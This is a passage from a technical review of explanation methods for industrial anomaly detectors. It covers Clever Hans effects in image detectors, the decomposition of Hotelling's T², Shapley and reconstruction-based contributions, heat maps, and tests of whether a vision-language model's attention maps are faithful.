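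Averaging the three detectors' scores helped somewhat. The team first had to rescale each detector's scores to the same mean and spread because the raw scores were not comparable. The combination had a lower AUROC than the one-class network but also a lower Clever Hans score.

This evidence has gaps. The match is a strict measure, so a detector that reacted to the defect but also to much else would get a low value too. The method that divides up the score might be inaccurate. The 2020 experiments did not test whether a detector with a high Clever Hans score fails when conditions change.

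### When cleaner images hide defects

Five years later, several of the same researchers ran that test in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They examined D2Neighbors, a detector that compares the pixels of a photograph with those of the closest good examples, using five products from MVTec AD on which it worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

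They again divided the score among the pixels, and this time also among frequencies. High frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next, such as grain or noise, and low frequencies are gradual changes across the image. The real defects showed up mostly in the middle frequencies, but a good part of the score came from high frequencies, in places such as the lettering on a capsule, specks on a pill or the bristles of a toothbrush.

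A made-up example shows how the design produces this. Each photograph has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 150,528 numbers between −1 and 1. Suppose noise makes each number in a new photograph differ by about 0.02 from the closest stored one. D2Neighbors adds up the squared differences, so the noise contributes 150,528 × 0.02², or about 60. A defect covering 10 by 10 pixels affects 300 numbers, and if each differs by 0.4, the defect contributes 300 × 0.4², or 48. A good part then scores about 60 and a defective one about 108, so a threshold of 80 separates them.

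Now suppose somebody installs better software for shrinking the photographs, and it smooths away the noise in new photographs but not in the stored ones. If new and stored photographs had each contributed half the noise, the noise now adds only 30 to the score. The defective part therefore scores 78 and passes, although the defect is as visible as before.

Kauffmann and colleagues made such a change by training the detectors on photographs shrunk by a coarse method, then testing them on photographs shrunk by a common method that smooths the transitions between pixels. The share of defective parts that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. A plant could make the same change without noticing, by updating an image library.

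The table gives average F1 scores for the five products. The three versions of D2Neighbors differ in how they add up the pixel differences. Adding absolute differences gives small, widespread ones the most weight, and adding fourth powers gives them the least. In the last two columns, the detector blurs every photograph before doing anything else, both in training and in use.

| Detector | Original | Smoother resizing | Original, with blur | Smoother resizing, with blur |
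|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squares | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The order of the losses is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism. Versions that give more weight to small differences lost more when the noise disappeared. The blur, which removes high frequencies from the start, almost eliminated the loss in every case.

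A classifier trained on labelled defects can learn to ignore noise, because noise doesn't help it tell good parts from bad, but D2Neighbors cannot learn this because it is trained only on good parts.

The explanation for PatchCore is less certain. Its score comes from a single patch, so noise spread over the whole photograph cannot add up in the same way. Its performance fell mainly on toothbrushes, where its F1 score dropped from 0.89 to 0.64. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the smoothing weakened the thin bent bristles so much that the network's features no longer captured them.

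The blur used for the repair removes much the same detail as the smoother resizing did, so its success against that change is not evidence that it would help with a new lamp or a dirty lens. It might also erase the defect on a product with hair-thin cracks. The study covers only five products, which the team selected because D2Neighbors handled them well.

With less noise in the images, a detector can treat every part as normal and raise no alarm, so the line would appear to be running unusually well, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin. People usually expect trouble from worse images, which is visible because the detector flags too many parts.

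Even without an explanation, a plant that reran its labelled parts after the software update would have seen the F1 score drop. This is a strong reason to repeat the test after every change. But the test on the original photographs gave no warning, and a plant cannot try every possible change in advance. The analysis by frequency helped the researchers choose which change to try and find the repair.

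### Steel links in a real factory

Hönel and Nordqvist encountered a similar problem with messier images. They studied forged steel coupling links, using a robot to turn each one in front of a camera and taking about 120 photographs per link. The steel and the background both reflected the flash, and the dents and scratches were often subtler than the embossing on the links. They trained CS-Flow on 3,424 photographs of defect-free links and tested it on 568 photographs, 165 of which showed a defect.

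The detector seemed fairly capable, with an AUROC of 0.871, but most of the high-scoring pixels were in the background of the photographs. Some good links scored far higher than defective ones. The researchers suspected that the links appeared in too many positions and that the detector had learned something like their average, a blurred double silhouette that matched no single photograph.

Blacking out the background lowered the AUROC to about 0.80, and many of the high scores still lay there. Cropping and centring each link brought the AUROC back to 0.867 but did not remove the high scores in the wrong places. Using only photographs from similar angles raised it to 0.909 and often put the high scores near the defect, though this also made the test easier.

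A different detector, GLASS, finally worked. It trains on good parts with artificial defects added, and it reached 0.941 on the centred photographs. Its high scores agreed well with the marked defects and never fell on the background. The team judged this by eye and reports no figure for the agreement, and the case concerns one product. Both 0.871 and 0.941 look like respectable results for a difficult part, and a reader couldn't tell from these two numbers that one detector was reacting to the background.

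Scores were useful for testing a specific suspicion. Hönel and Nordqvist ran the cable experiment to find out whether changes of position confused CS-Flow. When the detector had trained only on upright cables, good cables rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees scored between 1.28 and 1.64, well above the threshold, so it wrongly rejected all of them. After training that included rotated cables, it handled them correctly and wrongly rejected only one of 58 good upright cables. Lee similarly used scores to test whether Clef-flash's decision depended on the defect, by replacing blocks of a photograph.

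Problems like these are probably more common than benchmark results suggest. *ISP-AD* (2025) introduces a large set of images of screen-printed surfaces, including real defects from the factory floor, and argues that most public datasets favour ideal imaging conditions and so overstate how well detectors will work in industry. Small, faint defects on widely varying patterns "significantly limited" detection, especially when the detector had to mark the exact pixels. When the imaging made defects such as pinholes stand out clearly, training on artificial defects alone gave nearly perfect results. The same detector can therefore have very different error rates with two different cameras.

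### Which audit questions a score can answer

An auditor with access to the detector and to labelled parts can check a lot without explanations. The table assumes that the auditor can run new parts through the detector but sees only the scores, with no heat map or other output.

| Question | Can scores answer it? | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| How many good parts does it reject? | Yes | Held-out good parts from current production |
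| How many defective parts does it pass? | Yes, for the kinds tested | Labelled parts with each kind of defect |
| How many flags will be false? | Yes | Both error rates and the line's defect rate |
| Is it better than the previous version? | Yes | The same labelled parts, with a threshold set separately for each version |
| Will it still work after a given change? | Yes, if somebody tries that change | Labelled parts photographed or processed in the new way |
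| Which changes would make it fail? | No | Knowledge of what the score depends on |
| Did it flag this part because of the defect? | Not from the one score | A faithful explanation, or scores for edited photographs |
| Which requirement does the part break? | No | The part and its specification |

The second answer holds only for kinds of defect that have already occurred. An escape rate for scratches and dents cannot be used to estimate the escape rate for a new kind of defect.

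Scores can also hint that conditions have changed. While new parts resemble the held-out ones, the p-values of good parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most start to fall near 0, something has made good parts look abnormal. If they crowd near 1, the photographs may have become cleaner than those the plant used to set its threshold, and defective parts may be getting through. Control room staff who only count flags would notice the first problem but miss the second.

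## Splitting a score into contributions from each measurement

Quality engineers had alarms without explanations long before machine learning. A plant that takes ten measurements of every part can keep a control chart for each measurement, but these charts miss parts whose measurements are individually acceptable but unusual in combination. In 1947 the statistician Harold Hotelling published a method that combines the measurements into a single number, T², and applied it to bombsights. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* (Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis, 2009) lists four requirements for such methods. The hardest to meet is that engineers should be able to identify the problem when the chart signals one.

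T² measures how far a part lies from the average good part, allowing for the way measurements vary together:

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the part's measurements and μ the list of their averages over good parts. S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how strongly each pair moves together. If there are two measurements with correlation r, both expressed in standard deviations from their averages, the formula becomes

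T² = (x₁² − 2r·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − r²)

### Three rods with the same score

Suppose a plant measures the length and weight of moulded plastic rods. Longer rods tend to weigh more, with a correlation of 0.9. If the measurements follow a bell curve, 99.73% of good rods have a T² below 11.83, so the plant uses that as its limit. It then measures three rods, each with a T² of 20.

Rod A is slightly long (1) and slightly light (−1). Both values are ordinary, but a longer rod should be heavier, so there may be an air bubble inside. Rod B is moderately long (1.949) and of exactly average weight (0). Rod C is far too long and far too heavy (4.359 for both), perhaps because it came from the wrong mould.

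In 1995, Mason, Tracy and Young showed how to split T² into independent parts. The method takes one measurement on its own, then the next one given the first. The part for length is x₁². For a given length, the expected weight is 0.9 × x₁, and the variance that remains once the length is known is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The part for weight is the squared gap between the actual and expected weights, divided by this remaining variance. Rod A has an expected weight of 0.9 and an actual weight of −1, so the gap is 1.9 and the part for weight is 1.9² / 0.19 = 19.

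| Rod | Length | Weight | Length first, then weight | Weight first, then length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 + 19 | 1 + 19 |
| B | 1.949 | 0 | 3.8 + 16.2 | 0 + 20 |
| C | 4.359 | 4.359 | 19 + 1 | 19 + 1 |

This separates rod A, which has an ordinary length and a weight that doesn't fit it, from rod C, which has an extreme length and a weight that fits it well. Rod B is harder to interpret because the split depends on the order of the measurements. Bersimis and colleagues describe this decomposition as the most valued approach to the problem, but note that it isn't unique. Ten measurements can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, each of which can give a different split.

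### Averaging over the orders

Shapley values, which come from game theory, remove the dependence on order by averaging over all the orders. With two measurements, and each set of measurements worth its own T², the contribution of length is

½ × (T² of length alone) + ½ × (T² of both − T² of weight alone)

For rod B, this is ½ × 3.8 + ½ × (20 − 0) = 11.9, which leaves 8.1 for weight. Rods A and C both get 10 for length and 10 for weight. An operator who sees two equal bars on a screen cannot tell the rod with a bubble from the rod made in the wrong mould, because averaging removes the difference between 1 + 19 and 19 + 1.

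Rod B's weight is exactly average, yet it receives two-fifths of the score. This is arguably reasonable, since a rod of that length would normally weigh 1.75 standard deviations more than average. But if the rod is fine and the length gauge is faulty, the weight has nothing to do with the problem. When one measurement is wrong and the other is at its mean, the unaffected one always receives r²/2 of the score, here 40.5%, so its contribution grows with the error and eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

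In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) simulated two correlated sensors, only one of them anomalous. As the anomaly grew, the probability that a test based on Shapley values would wrongly flag the normal sensor approached 1. With a test based on each sensor's reading alone, that probability stayed reasonably small. They also proved that the two tests are equivalent when the sensors are independent, so computing Shapley values has no benefit in that case.

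However, a test of single readings would miss rod A, whose length and weight are both ordinary. The disadvantage of Shapley values also varies with the setting. Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, repeated the comparison with classifiers that know the distribution of anomalous readings as well as normal ones. When one of two sensors had a constant error, the Shapley test was worse if the correlation was strongly negative and better if it was strongly positive. A factory rarely knows what its anomalies will look like, so the 2025 setting is probably closer to ordinary use. Both results concern only two correlated sensors.

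The exact calculation also becomes slow, because the number of sets doubles with every added measurement. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, avoid this for T² by setting absent measurements to their averages instead of leaving them out. The contribution of measurement k is then its deviation from the average, multiplied by the k-th entry of S⁻¹(x − μ). With this method, Rod B gets 20 for length and 0 for weight. The two ways of handling absent measurements are equivalent only when the measurements are uncorrelated, though the paper describes them as equivalent. Rod B's length scores 20 with the weight set to its average and 3.8 with the weight left out.

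Rods A and C still both get 10 for length and 10 for weight. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also provide a version that distinguishes the two rods by assigning some of the score to pairs of measurements. Rod A gets about 0.5 for each measurement and 18.9 for the pair, while rod C gets 190 for each measurement and −360 for the pair. C's large numbers are awkward to show an operator, but the sign of the pair term is informative. In this example, it is positive when length and weight contradict their usual relationship and negative when they follow it.

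### Smearing in contribution plots

Process engineers often look at a contribution plot, a bar chart with one bar per measurement. *Analysis of smearing-out in contribution plot based fault isolation* attributes the plot's popularity to its not needing data from past faults. One common version for T² multiplies the deviations by the square root of S⁻¹ and squares each result, so the bars add up to T². The multiplication mixes correlated measurements, so a fault in one raises the bars of others, which engineers call smearing. Rod B's bars are 14.4 for length and 5.6 for weight.

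Smearing can even make the tallest bar belong to a sensor that has no fault. *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008) shows this for the squared prediction error, a companion to T². A model describes the normal readings by a few underlying patterns, and the error is the squared size of the part they leave unexplained. Suppose that for three sensors the unexplained part always lies along one direction, (6/7, 3/7, 2/7). If sensor 3 alone is off by 7 units, the unexplained part is (12/7, 6/7, 4/7), and the squared values are about 2.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The faulty sensor has the shortest bar, and it would still have the shortest bar if the fault were larger.

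Their remedy is the reconstruction-based contribution, which measures how far the score falls when one measurement is changed to the value that lowers the score most and the others stay the same. Giving rod A a weight that fits its length, or a length that fits its weight, lowers T² from 20 to 1, so each contribution is 19. For rod C, changing either measurement can lower the score only to 19, so each contribution is 1. The table compares the methods, with length before weight in each cell.

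| Method | Rod A | Rod B | Rod C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, absent measurements left out | 10, 10 | 11.9, 8.1 | 10, 10 |
| Shapley, absent measurements set to average | 10, 10 | 20, 0 | 10, 10 |
| Contribution plot | 10, 10 | 14.4, 5.6 | 10, 10 |
| Reconstruction-based | 19, 19 | 20, 16.2 | 1, 1 |

Only reconstruction separates A from C here, though its contributions no longer add up to the score. Alcala and Qin prove that if one sensor is at fault, and the fault is large enough to make normal variation negligible, no other sensor will have a larger reconstruction-based contribution, but others can tie with it. In the three-sensor example all three get 4, so the engineer can't tell which one is at fault. *Analysis of smearing-out in contribution plot based fault isolation* confirms that smearing also remains, and this method gives rod B's average weight a larger contribution than any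 other method in the table does.

To test faults of moderate size, Alcala and Qin simulated a process with six sensors and added 2,000 random faults, each in one sensor. Among faults detected by the squared prediction error, the traditional plot of that error identified the right sensor 78.3% of the time and the reconstruction-based version 90.9%. With an index that combines the error with T², the figures were 95.3% and 97.9%. The choice of index therefore mattered at least as much as the use of reconstruction. The simulation did not include faults in several sensors at once, which may occur in a real plant.

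Newer work still splits T² into contributions that add up to the total. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) splits it this way for the coefficients of a regression model and flags each component whose contribution exceeds its own limit. Alcala and Qin had warned that smearing makes such limits unsuitable for identifying the cause, even with their own method, because a limit calculated from good parts flags any unusual contribution, including those made unusual by smearing.

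### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

T² has a formula that engineers can take apart by hand. For a neural network, one option is Integrated Gradients, which compares the flagged part with a baseline, usually a normal example. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the part x and tracks how sensitive the score is to each measurement along the way:

contribution of i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of the score in measurement i along the line

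The contributions add up to the difference between the part's score and the baseline's. The detector's score must be differentiable, which excludes isolation forests.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If T² is the score and the average rod is the baseline, rod B gets 20 for length and 0 for weight. But the plant could also compare B with a good rod of the same length, which would weigh about 1.75 and have a T² of 3.8. Only the weight differs, so length gets 0 and weight gets 16.2. Rod B is both too long compared with the average rod and too light for its length, so the choice of baseline affects where the technician looks for the fault.

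Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, recommend using the nearest normal example as the baseline. They cluster the most normal of the training examples, keep a few from each cluster so that every operating mode is represented, and choose the one closest to the anomaly. This suits equipment with separate heating and cooling modes, for instance, because an average over both modes may describe a state that never occurs. They prove that two nearly identical baselines with the same score and the same distance from the anomaly give nearly identical contributions. They also describe an anomaly equally far from two normal examples, where using one as the baseline assigns the whole contribution to the first measurement and using the other assigns it to the second. They accept both answers as valid.

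They tested the method on a ventilation unit with a failing temperature sensor and on a small aircraft whose fuel pump partially failed in flight. Technicians marked the relevant measurements, and the error was the average difference between their labels and the contributions. The comparison included SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the detector's responses around the flagged point.

| Data | Measurements | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME |
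|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 16 | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% |
| Ventilation unit | 12 | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% |

Integrated Gradients did best on both, but the percentages are less impressive than they look because they are averages over all the measurements. An explanation that assigned nothing to any measurement would have an error of 6.3% on the aircraft and 8.3% on the ventilation unit. If the contributions add up to 1, an error of 6.0% means that only about half of the total agreed with the technicians' labels. The 854 anomalous observations also come from only two failures. Agreement with technicians shows that an explanation is correct but doesn't show that it is faithful.

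SHAP also needs a baseline, which consists of background data that stand in for absent measurements. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selects background examples that resemble the anomaly, to preserve the relationships between measurements. For rod B, this would favour other long rods and so shift the contribution towards weight. The contributions cannot be interpreted without the baseline, so a plant should record both.

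### Changing one measurement at a time

AcME-AD works with any detector that returns a score. It replaces one measurement with a range of values from the data, keeps the others fixed, and records what happens to the score. Zaccaria, Masiero and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Efficient and Flexible Interpretability of Data-driven Anomaly Detection in Industrial Processes*, combine four quantities into a measurement's importance:

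- the largest difference in score that the changes produce (weight 0.3);
- whether any change turns the verdict from anomalous to normal (0.3);
- how small a change is enough to do so (0.2);
- how far the original score lies above the lowest score reached (0.2).

The weights are defaults that the user can change, so the ranking partly reflects a choice about what "important" means. The method also works poorly for rods like C, where changing only the length or only the weight never brings T² below 19. Neither measurement then gets any credit for changing the verdict, although both are grossly wrong.

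Zaccaria and colleagues first tested AcME-AD on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 variables. They chose a fault in the temperature of the cooling water entering a condenser, for which earlier research had identified the separator temperature as the responsible variable. AcME-AD often ranked that variable first or second, but reactor pressure ranked higher overall. They say that reactor pressure influences the separator temperature through one other variable, and that the detector, an isolation forest, may have used this relationship. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

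Speed is the clearer advantage. One explanation took 3 seconds, while KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, took 62 seconds using a tenth of the training data as background. On hourly records from a packaging machine, which had 162 variables and far fewer rows, one explanation took 19 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 66 seconds using all the data as background.

The packaging records had no labels, so experts chose among several detectors by checking whether each one's important variables matched what they knew about the machine. This is a sensible way to reject a detector that relies on something irrelevant. However, a detector can rely on the variables the experts expect and still miss many faults, and without labels nobody could count how many it missed.

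### Showing measurements in order of importance

An inspector who can decide from a short list of measurements doesn't need their exact shares of the score. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) proposes revealing measurements one at a time, most important first, until the analyst is confident. It compares two ways to order the measurements. The "marginal" approach starts with the measurement that looks most unusual on its own, then adds the one that makes the combination most unusual. The "dropout" approach starts with the measurement whose removal makes the example look most normal.

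The analyst would see that rod C is anomalous from its length alone. Rod A's first value would look ordinary, and the problem would appear only with the second, as in the 1 + 19 split.

Testing this with people on a large scale would have been expensive, so the team simulated the analyst. They used the true labels to train a separate classifier for every subset of measurements. They then counted how many measurements had to be revealed before the estimated probability that the example was normal fell to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The tests covered more than 10,000 benchmarks built from seven datasets.

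Every method beat a random order. The marginal methods were never significantly worse than dropout, and they were significantly better on four of the seven datasets. The team suggests that removing a single measurement often changes the score too little to give a clear first choice. Considering measurements jointly brought almost no benefit over ranking each one separately, probably more because of the data than the methods. For most of the datasets, a single measurement was enough if it was the best possible choice, so those datasets contained few anomalies like rod A. Real inspectors may also have difficulty reading several values at once, which the simulated analyst did not.

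### Rules extracted from a detector

Quality staff can easily check a rule such as "normal if length is between 99 and 101 mm and weight is between 48 and 52 g" because it resembles a specification. In *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability*, Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins (2019) derive such rules from a one-class support vector machine. They group the examples that the detector accepts and draw a box around each group. If a box also contains an example that the detector rejects, they divide the group further. Each remaining box becomes a rule. Staff can then compare a flagged part with the limits of a nearby box to see which measurements would have to change for the part to count as normal.

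Boxes describe correlated measurements poorly. For the rods, a box from −3 to 3 in both length and weight would include rod A. Excluding it takes a chain of small boxes along the diagonal where good rods lie. In tests on six datasets, the variant that covered the most examples with error-free rules also tended to need more rules, and for some methods the number of rules rose abruptly on the datasets with more variables. An auditor would struggle to check a description of a detector that contained five hundred rules.

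In *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2021) instead train a second model to imitate the detector using at most ten variables, and estimate how well it does so on new data. They report that the second model can often correct the detector's mistakes. This may be useful in production, but the second model does not faithfully explain the detector where the two disagree.

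### How well the methods agree

Several comparisons from 2026 give reason to be cautious about these contributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier study of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper traces such disagreements to choices that users seldom see, including the baseline and the treatment of absent inputs. In the table of rods, four reasonable methods also disagree, assigning rod B's weight contributions that range from 0 to 16.2.

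A detector's own scores for each variable are no more reliable. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) used these scores from three detectors that performed well to locate the anomaly, and the results were almost indistinguishable from random guessing. They were worst for faults that affected between 4 and 12 variables on average, and best for a type that affected about 140.

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) tested contributions read directly from an isolation forest on synthetic data where the responsible variables were known. The AUROC for ranking those variables above the rest was 0.498 and 0.499 in two tests, no better than guessing. Contributions from ECOD, another detector, were far better. The best results came from WAND, which the paper introduces, so an independent test would be useful. A plant planning to use built-in contributions should test them on its own detector with faults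 whose location it knows.

### Why a contribution is not a root cause

Some papers treat the variable with the largest contribution as the cause of the fault. *Time-varying Multivariate Statistical Process Control for Solar Photovoltaic Monitoring* (2024), for example, states that the variable with the highest score in the contribution plot "is the root cause of the process fault". Smearing alone makes this inference unsafe, but it would be unsafe even with perfect contributions, because they divide up a score that contains no information about cause and effect.

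Sipple and Youssef studied a ventilation unit whose airflow was well above the set value and whose hot-water valve stayed open while the room was too cold. An anomaly detector can pick out these readings, but the underlying fault was an intermittent failure of the temperature sensor. A technician who replaced the valve because of its large contribution would have removed a working part. Sipple and Youssef therefore treat contributions as symptoms and leave the diagnosis to an expert.

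For one abnormal hour on the packaging machine, AcME-AD found that more occurrences of a certain alarm would have made the record normal. That alarm tends to accompany high production, so its absence was a sign that the machine was running slowly. Triggering the alarm would have lowered the score without fixing anything. Zaccaria and colleagues note that their method explains the model, not the physical process, but they also conclude that it helps users "pinpoint the root cause".

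*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that methods which change one input at a time also often ignore the dependence between sensors, and so test combinations of readings that the equipment would never produce. The detector's response to such a combination may reveal little about a real fault.

Contributions are still useful for deciding where to look first, which is what the operators at the Boxberg power station wanted them for. They are more useful when the display also shows the actual reading, the expected one and the baseline. For rod B, the display could show that the rod is 1.95 standard deviations longer than average and 1.75 lighter than its length predicts. The technician can then measure the length again with a second gauge. If the new value is close to average, the first gauge was wrong and the rod is good. If the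 new value matches the first, the next step is to check the scale and look for a bubble.

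## Showing where the anomaly is and what normal would look like

Technicians can act on a contribution because each measurement has a name and a gauge. Pixels have neither, so image detectors usually show contributions as a heat map, which marks a place but doesn't show what is wrong there. To see what is wrong, an inspector can compare that place with a photograph of a good part or with a counterfactual, an edited picture of the same part that the detector would pass.

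### Where heat maps come from

Some detectors produce a map while computing the score. The brightest point on PatchCore's map is the patch whose distance became the score. A reconstruction detector's map shows its errors, and the score is their sum or the largest of them. These maps are faithful almost by construction, but if the score is the largest value, a second bright spot had no influence on it and would matter only if the first were removed.

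A faithful map can also be incorrect. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, trained a reconstruction detector on images of good hazelnuts and screws from MVTec AD and used the largest pixel error as the score. The detector classified 90% of the hazelnuts correctly, though with a threshold chosen on the test images. But the error also rises where the network reconstructs a defect-free area badly, especially at borders. For one hazelnut with a cut in its shell, the explanations highlighted the top of the image and missed the cut.

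The team made these explanations with LIME and SHAP because a raw error map doesn't clearly separate a defect from its surroundings. For LIME, they divided the photograph into 100 regions, replaced some of them with their reconstructions, and measured how far the result differed from the original. That difference depends only on the squared errors in the replaced regions, so LIME in effect adds up the error map region by region, whereas the detector's decision depended on the single largest error. LIME never runs the detector on the altered photograph. It also highlighted the border of one nut instead of a small hole in the middle, but did better once the team had drawn the regions around the known defect.

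Gradient methods start from the finished score and measure how sensitive it is to each part of the image. Grad-CAM, a common one, uses a late layer of the network, which consists of many feature maps. Each feature map records how strongly some pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM gives every feature map a weight, the average gradient of the output with respect to that map, and combines them:

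heat map = positive part of ( weight₁ × feature map₁ + weight₂ × feature map₂ + … )

It then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. The weights are averages over all positions and the late layers are coarse, so the map only approximates what the output depended on. Kauffmann and colleagues used a related type of method, called a relevance method, to divide scores among pixels.

Grad-CAM can fail badly at locating defects. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), Jia, Zhao and Li applied it to classifiers that sort semiconductor wafer maps by the pattern of their defective chips. Two had a balanced accuracy of 0.90, but their heat maps hardly changed from wafer to wafer. For one classifier, nearly the same blob appeared in the upper left corner whatever the defect. The rank correlation between the heat maps and the positions of the defective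 chips was 0.04 for one and 0.02 for the other.

Attention weights have the loosest connection to the score. A transformer, the type of network behind most vision-language models, divides an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. The attention weights are the proportions in each mix. Plotted over the photograph, they show where one step of the calculation drew its information. They don't show whether that information raised or lowered the score, or whether it affected the answer at all.

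By contrast, a map that is part of the score can show what a detector relies on. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), which introduced Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD), treated horses as the anomaly. On some horse photographs, FCDD's map highlighted a watermark in the corner. The map missed the horse, but it was useful because it accurately showed what the score was based on.

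### Overlap tests and replacement tests

Researchers test whether a map is correct by comparing it with a hand-drawn outline of the defect. One measure of the match is pixel AUROC. Another measure, intersection over union, is the area shared by the highlighted region and the defect, divided by the total area the two cover. The pointing game checks only whether the brightest pixel lies inside the outline.

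A heat map can score well without using the image at all. Lee tested a heat map that was just a blurred spot at the centre of every image, and its average pixel AUROC was 0.760 on MVTec AD and 0.824 on VisA, presumably because the photographs are centred on the product. A supplier's heat map with a pixel AUROC of 0.80 may therefore be little better than a fixed spot.

Overlap also does not show what the model used. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a well-known brain-scan dataset in which a model can predict the type of tumour from parts of the scan outside the tumour. A map concentrated on the tumour would therefore not prove that the model relied on the tumour.

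Researchers test whether a map is faithful by changing the region it highlights and measuring how the model's output changes. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a paper on software that recognises AI-made pictures, accepts a map as an explanation only if deleting what it highlights moves the detector's score more than deleting what a trivial map highlights. A common version removes pixels in steps, starting with those brightest on the map, and records the model's confidence after each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. The score is at most 0.1 if confidence falls from 1 to 0 by the time a tenth of the pixels have gone, and at least 0.9 if it stays at 1 until nine-tenths have gone.

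Jia and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 200 defective photographs from MVTec AD. They trained four classifiers on labelled good and defective parts. For each classifier, they made one map with a method suited to its design (attention for ViT-Tiny, Grad-CAM for the others) and another with RISE, which covers random parts of the photograph 4,000 times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the classifier's confidence high.

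| Classifier | Overlap, own map | Overlap, RISE | Deletion, own map | Deletion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 + CBAM | 0.133 | 0.165 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.102 | 0.162 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.141 | 0.206 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.244 | 0.116 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

For every classifier, the map that overlapped better with the defect had the worse deletion score, so anyone choosing between the two maps by overlap would have picked the less faithful one. Jia and colleagues trained each classifier only once and call this part of their work exploratory.

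The result of a replacement test depends on what replaces the removed pixels. When Jia and colleagues used the background value on the wafer maps, ViT-Tiny's attention map had the best deletion score, 0.221 against 0.486 for ResNet18 (lower is better). When they blurred the pixels instead, ResNet18's map was best, at 0.559 against 0.693 for ViT-Tiny. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of defective chips leaves part of it visible, which worsens the score of a map that marks the cluster precisely. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that the choice of replacement also changed the order of the two best methods on breast scans. A deletion score therefore means little unless the supplier says what replaced the pixels.

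In a factory, the natural fill is the same area of a good part. The test then comes close to showing whether the detector would have passed this part without the defect, which is what matters to the plant.

### Clef-flash and its attention maps

Lee used that fill to test Clef-flash, the model that answers a question about a photograph with probabilities. Its large backbone processes the image and the question, and its small decision head turns the backbone's output into probabilities. The head has attention weights for 256 positions in the image. The model doesn't return these weights, but a developer can recover them and display them as a map of the head's attention across the image.

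On MVTec AD, Clef-flash detected defects well, with an AUROC of 0.924, but its head's attention map did not locate them. The map's average pixel AUROC on the 1,258 defective images was 0.391, well below the chance level of 0.5. The attention map of a different photograph of the same product scored higher, at 0.561. The map scored below chance for eight of the fifteen products and above it for one, with no clear result for the other six. Nobody knows why the map ranks defective pixels so low. Inverting it would turn 0.391 into 0.609, but Lee declined to do this because the decision would have been based on the result. Inversion would also have failed on the larger model, Clef, whose map scored 0.549.

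Lee then hid all 256 image positions from the head's attention. The AUROC did not change, and no image's verdict changed at the default threshold. The backbone condenses its input into a few summary vectors, and information about the image reaches the decision through those vectors. The attention map therefore shows a part of the model that the verdict hardly depends on.

The model's verdict depended on the defect. Lee divided each photograph into an 8 by 8 grid and replaced the blocks containing the defect with the same blocks from the most similar normal photograph. This reversed the verdict on 76.2% of the images that the model had flagged at its default threshold. Replacing the same number of random blocks elsewhere reversed the verdict on 3.4%. Pasting the defect into a photograph of a good part also raised the anomaly score more than pasting in defect-free material from another part.

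Lee also looked for a better map in the backbone's own attention. The attention weights from the words of the question to the image matched the defects well, at 0.863, but they depended heavily on the prompt. The figure fell to 0.613 when Lee changed only the question, to "Is this image in color?", and to 0.314 when he also removed the text describing an industrial inspection.

Another approach was to retrain the decision head on VisA photographs with artificial defects, rewarding it for attending to the defects. The new map scored 0.896 on MVTec AD, which was not used in the retraining. Detection AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.04.

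Lee tested whether any of these maps was faithful by replacing one block at a time, recording how far the model's anomaly score fell, and comparing the resulting ranking of the blocks with their ranking on the map. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 1.

| Map | Match with the marked defect | Correlation with the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decision head's attention | 0.391 | −0.016 |
| Backbone's attention | 0.863 | 0.030 |
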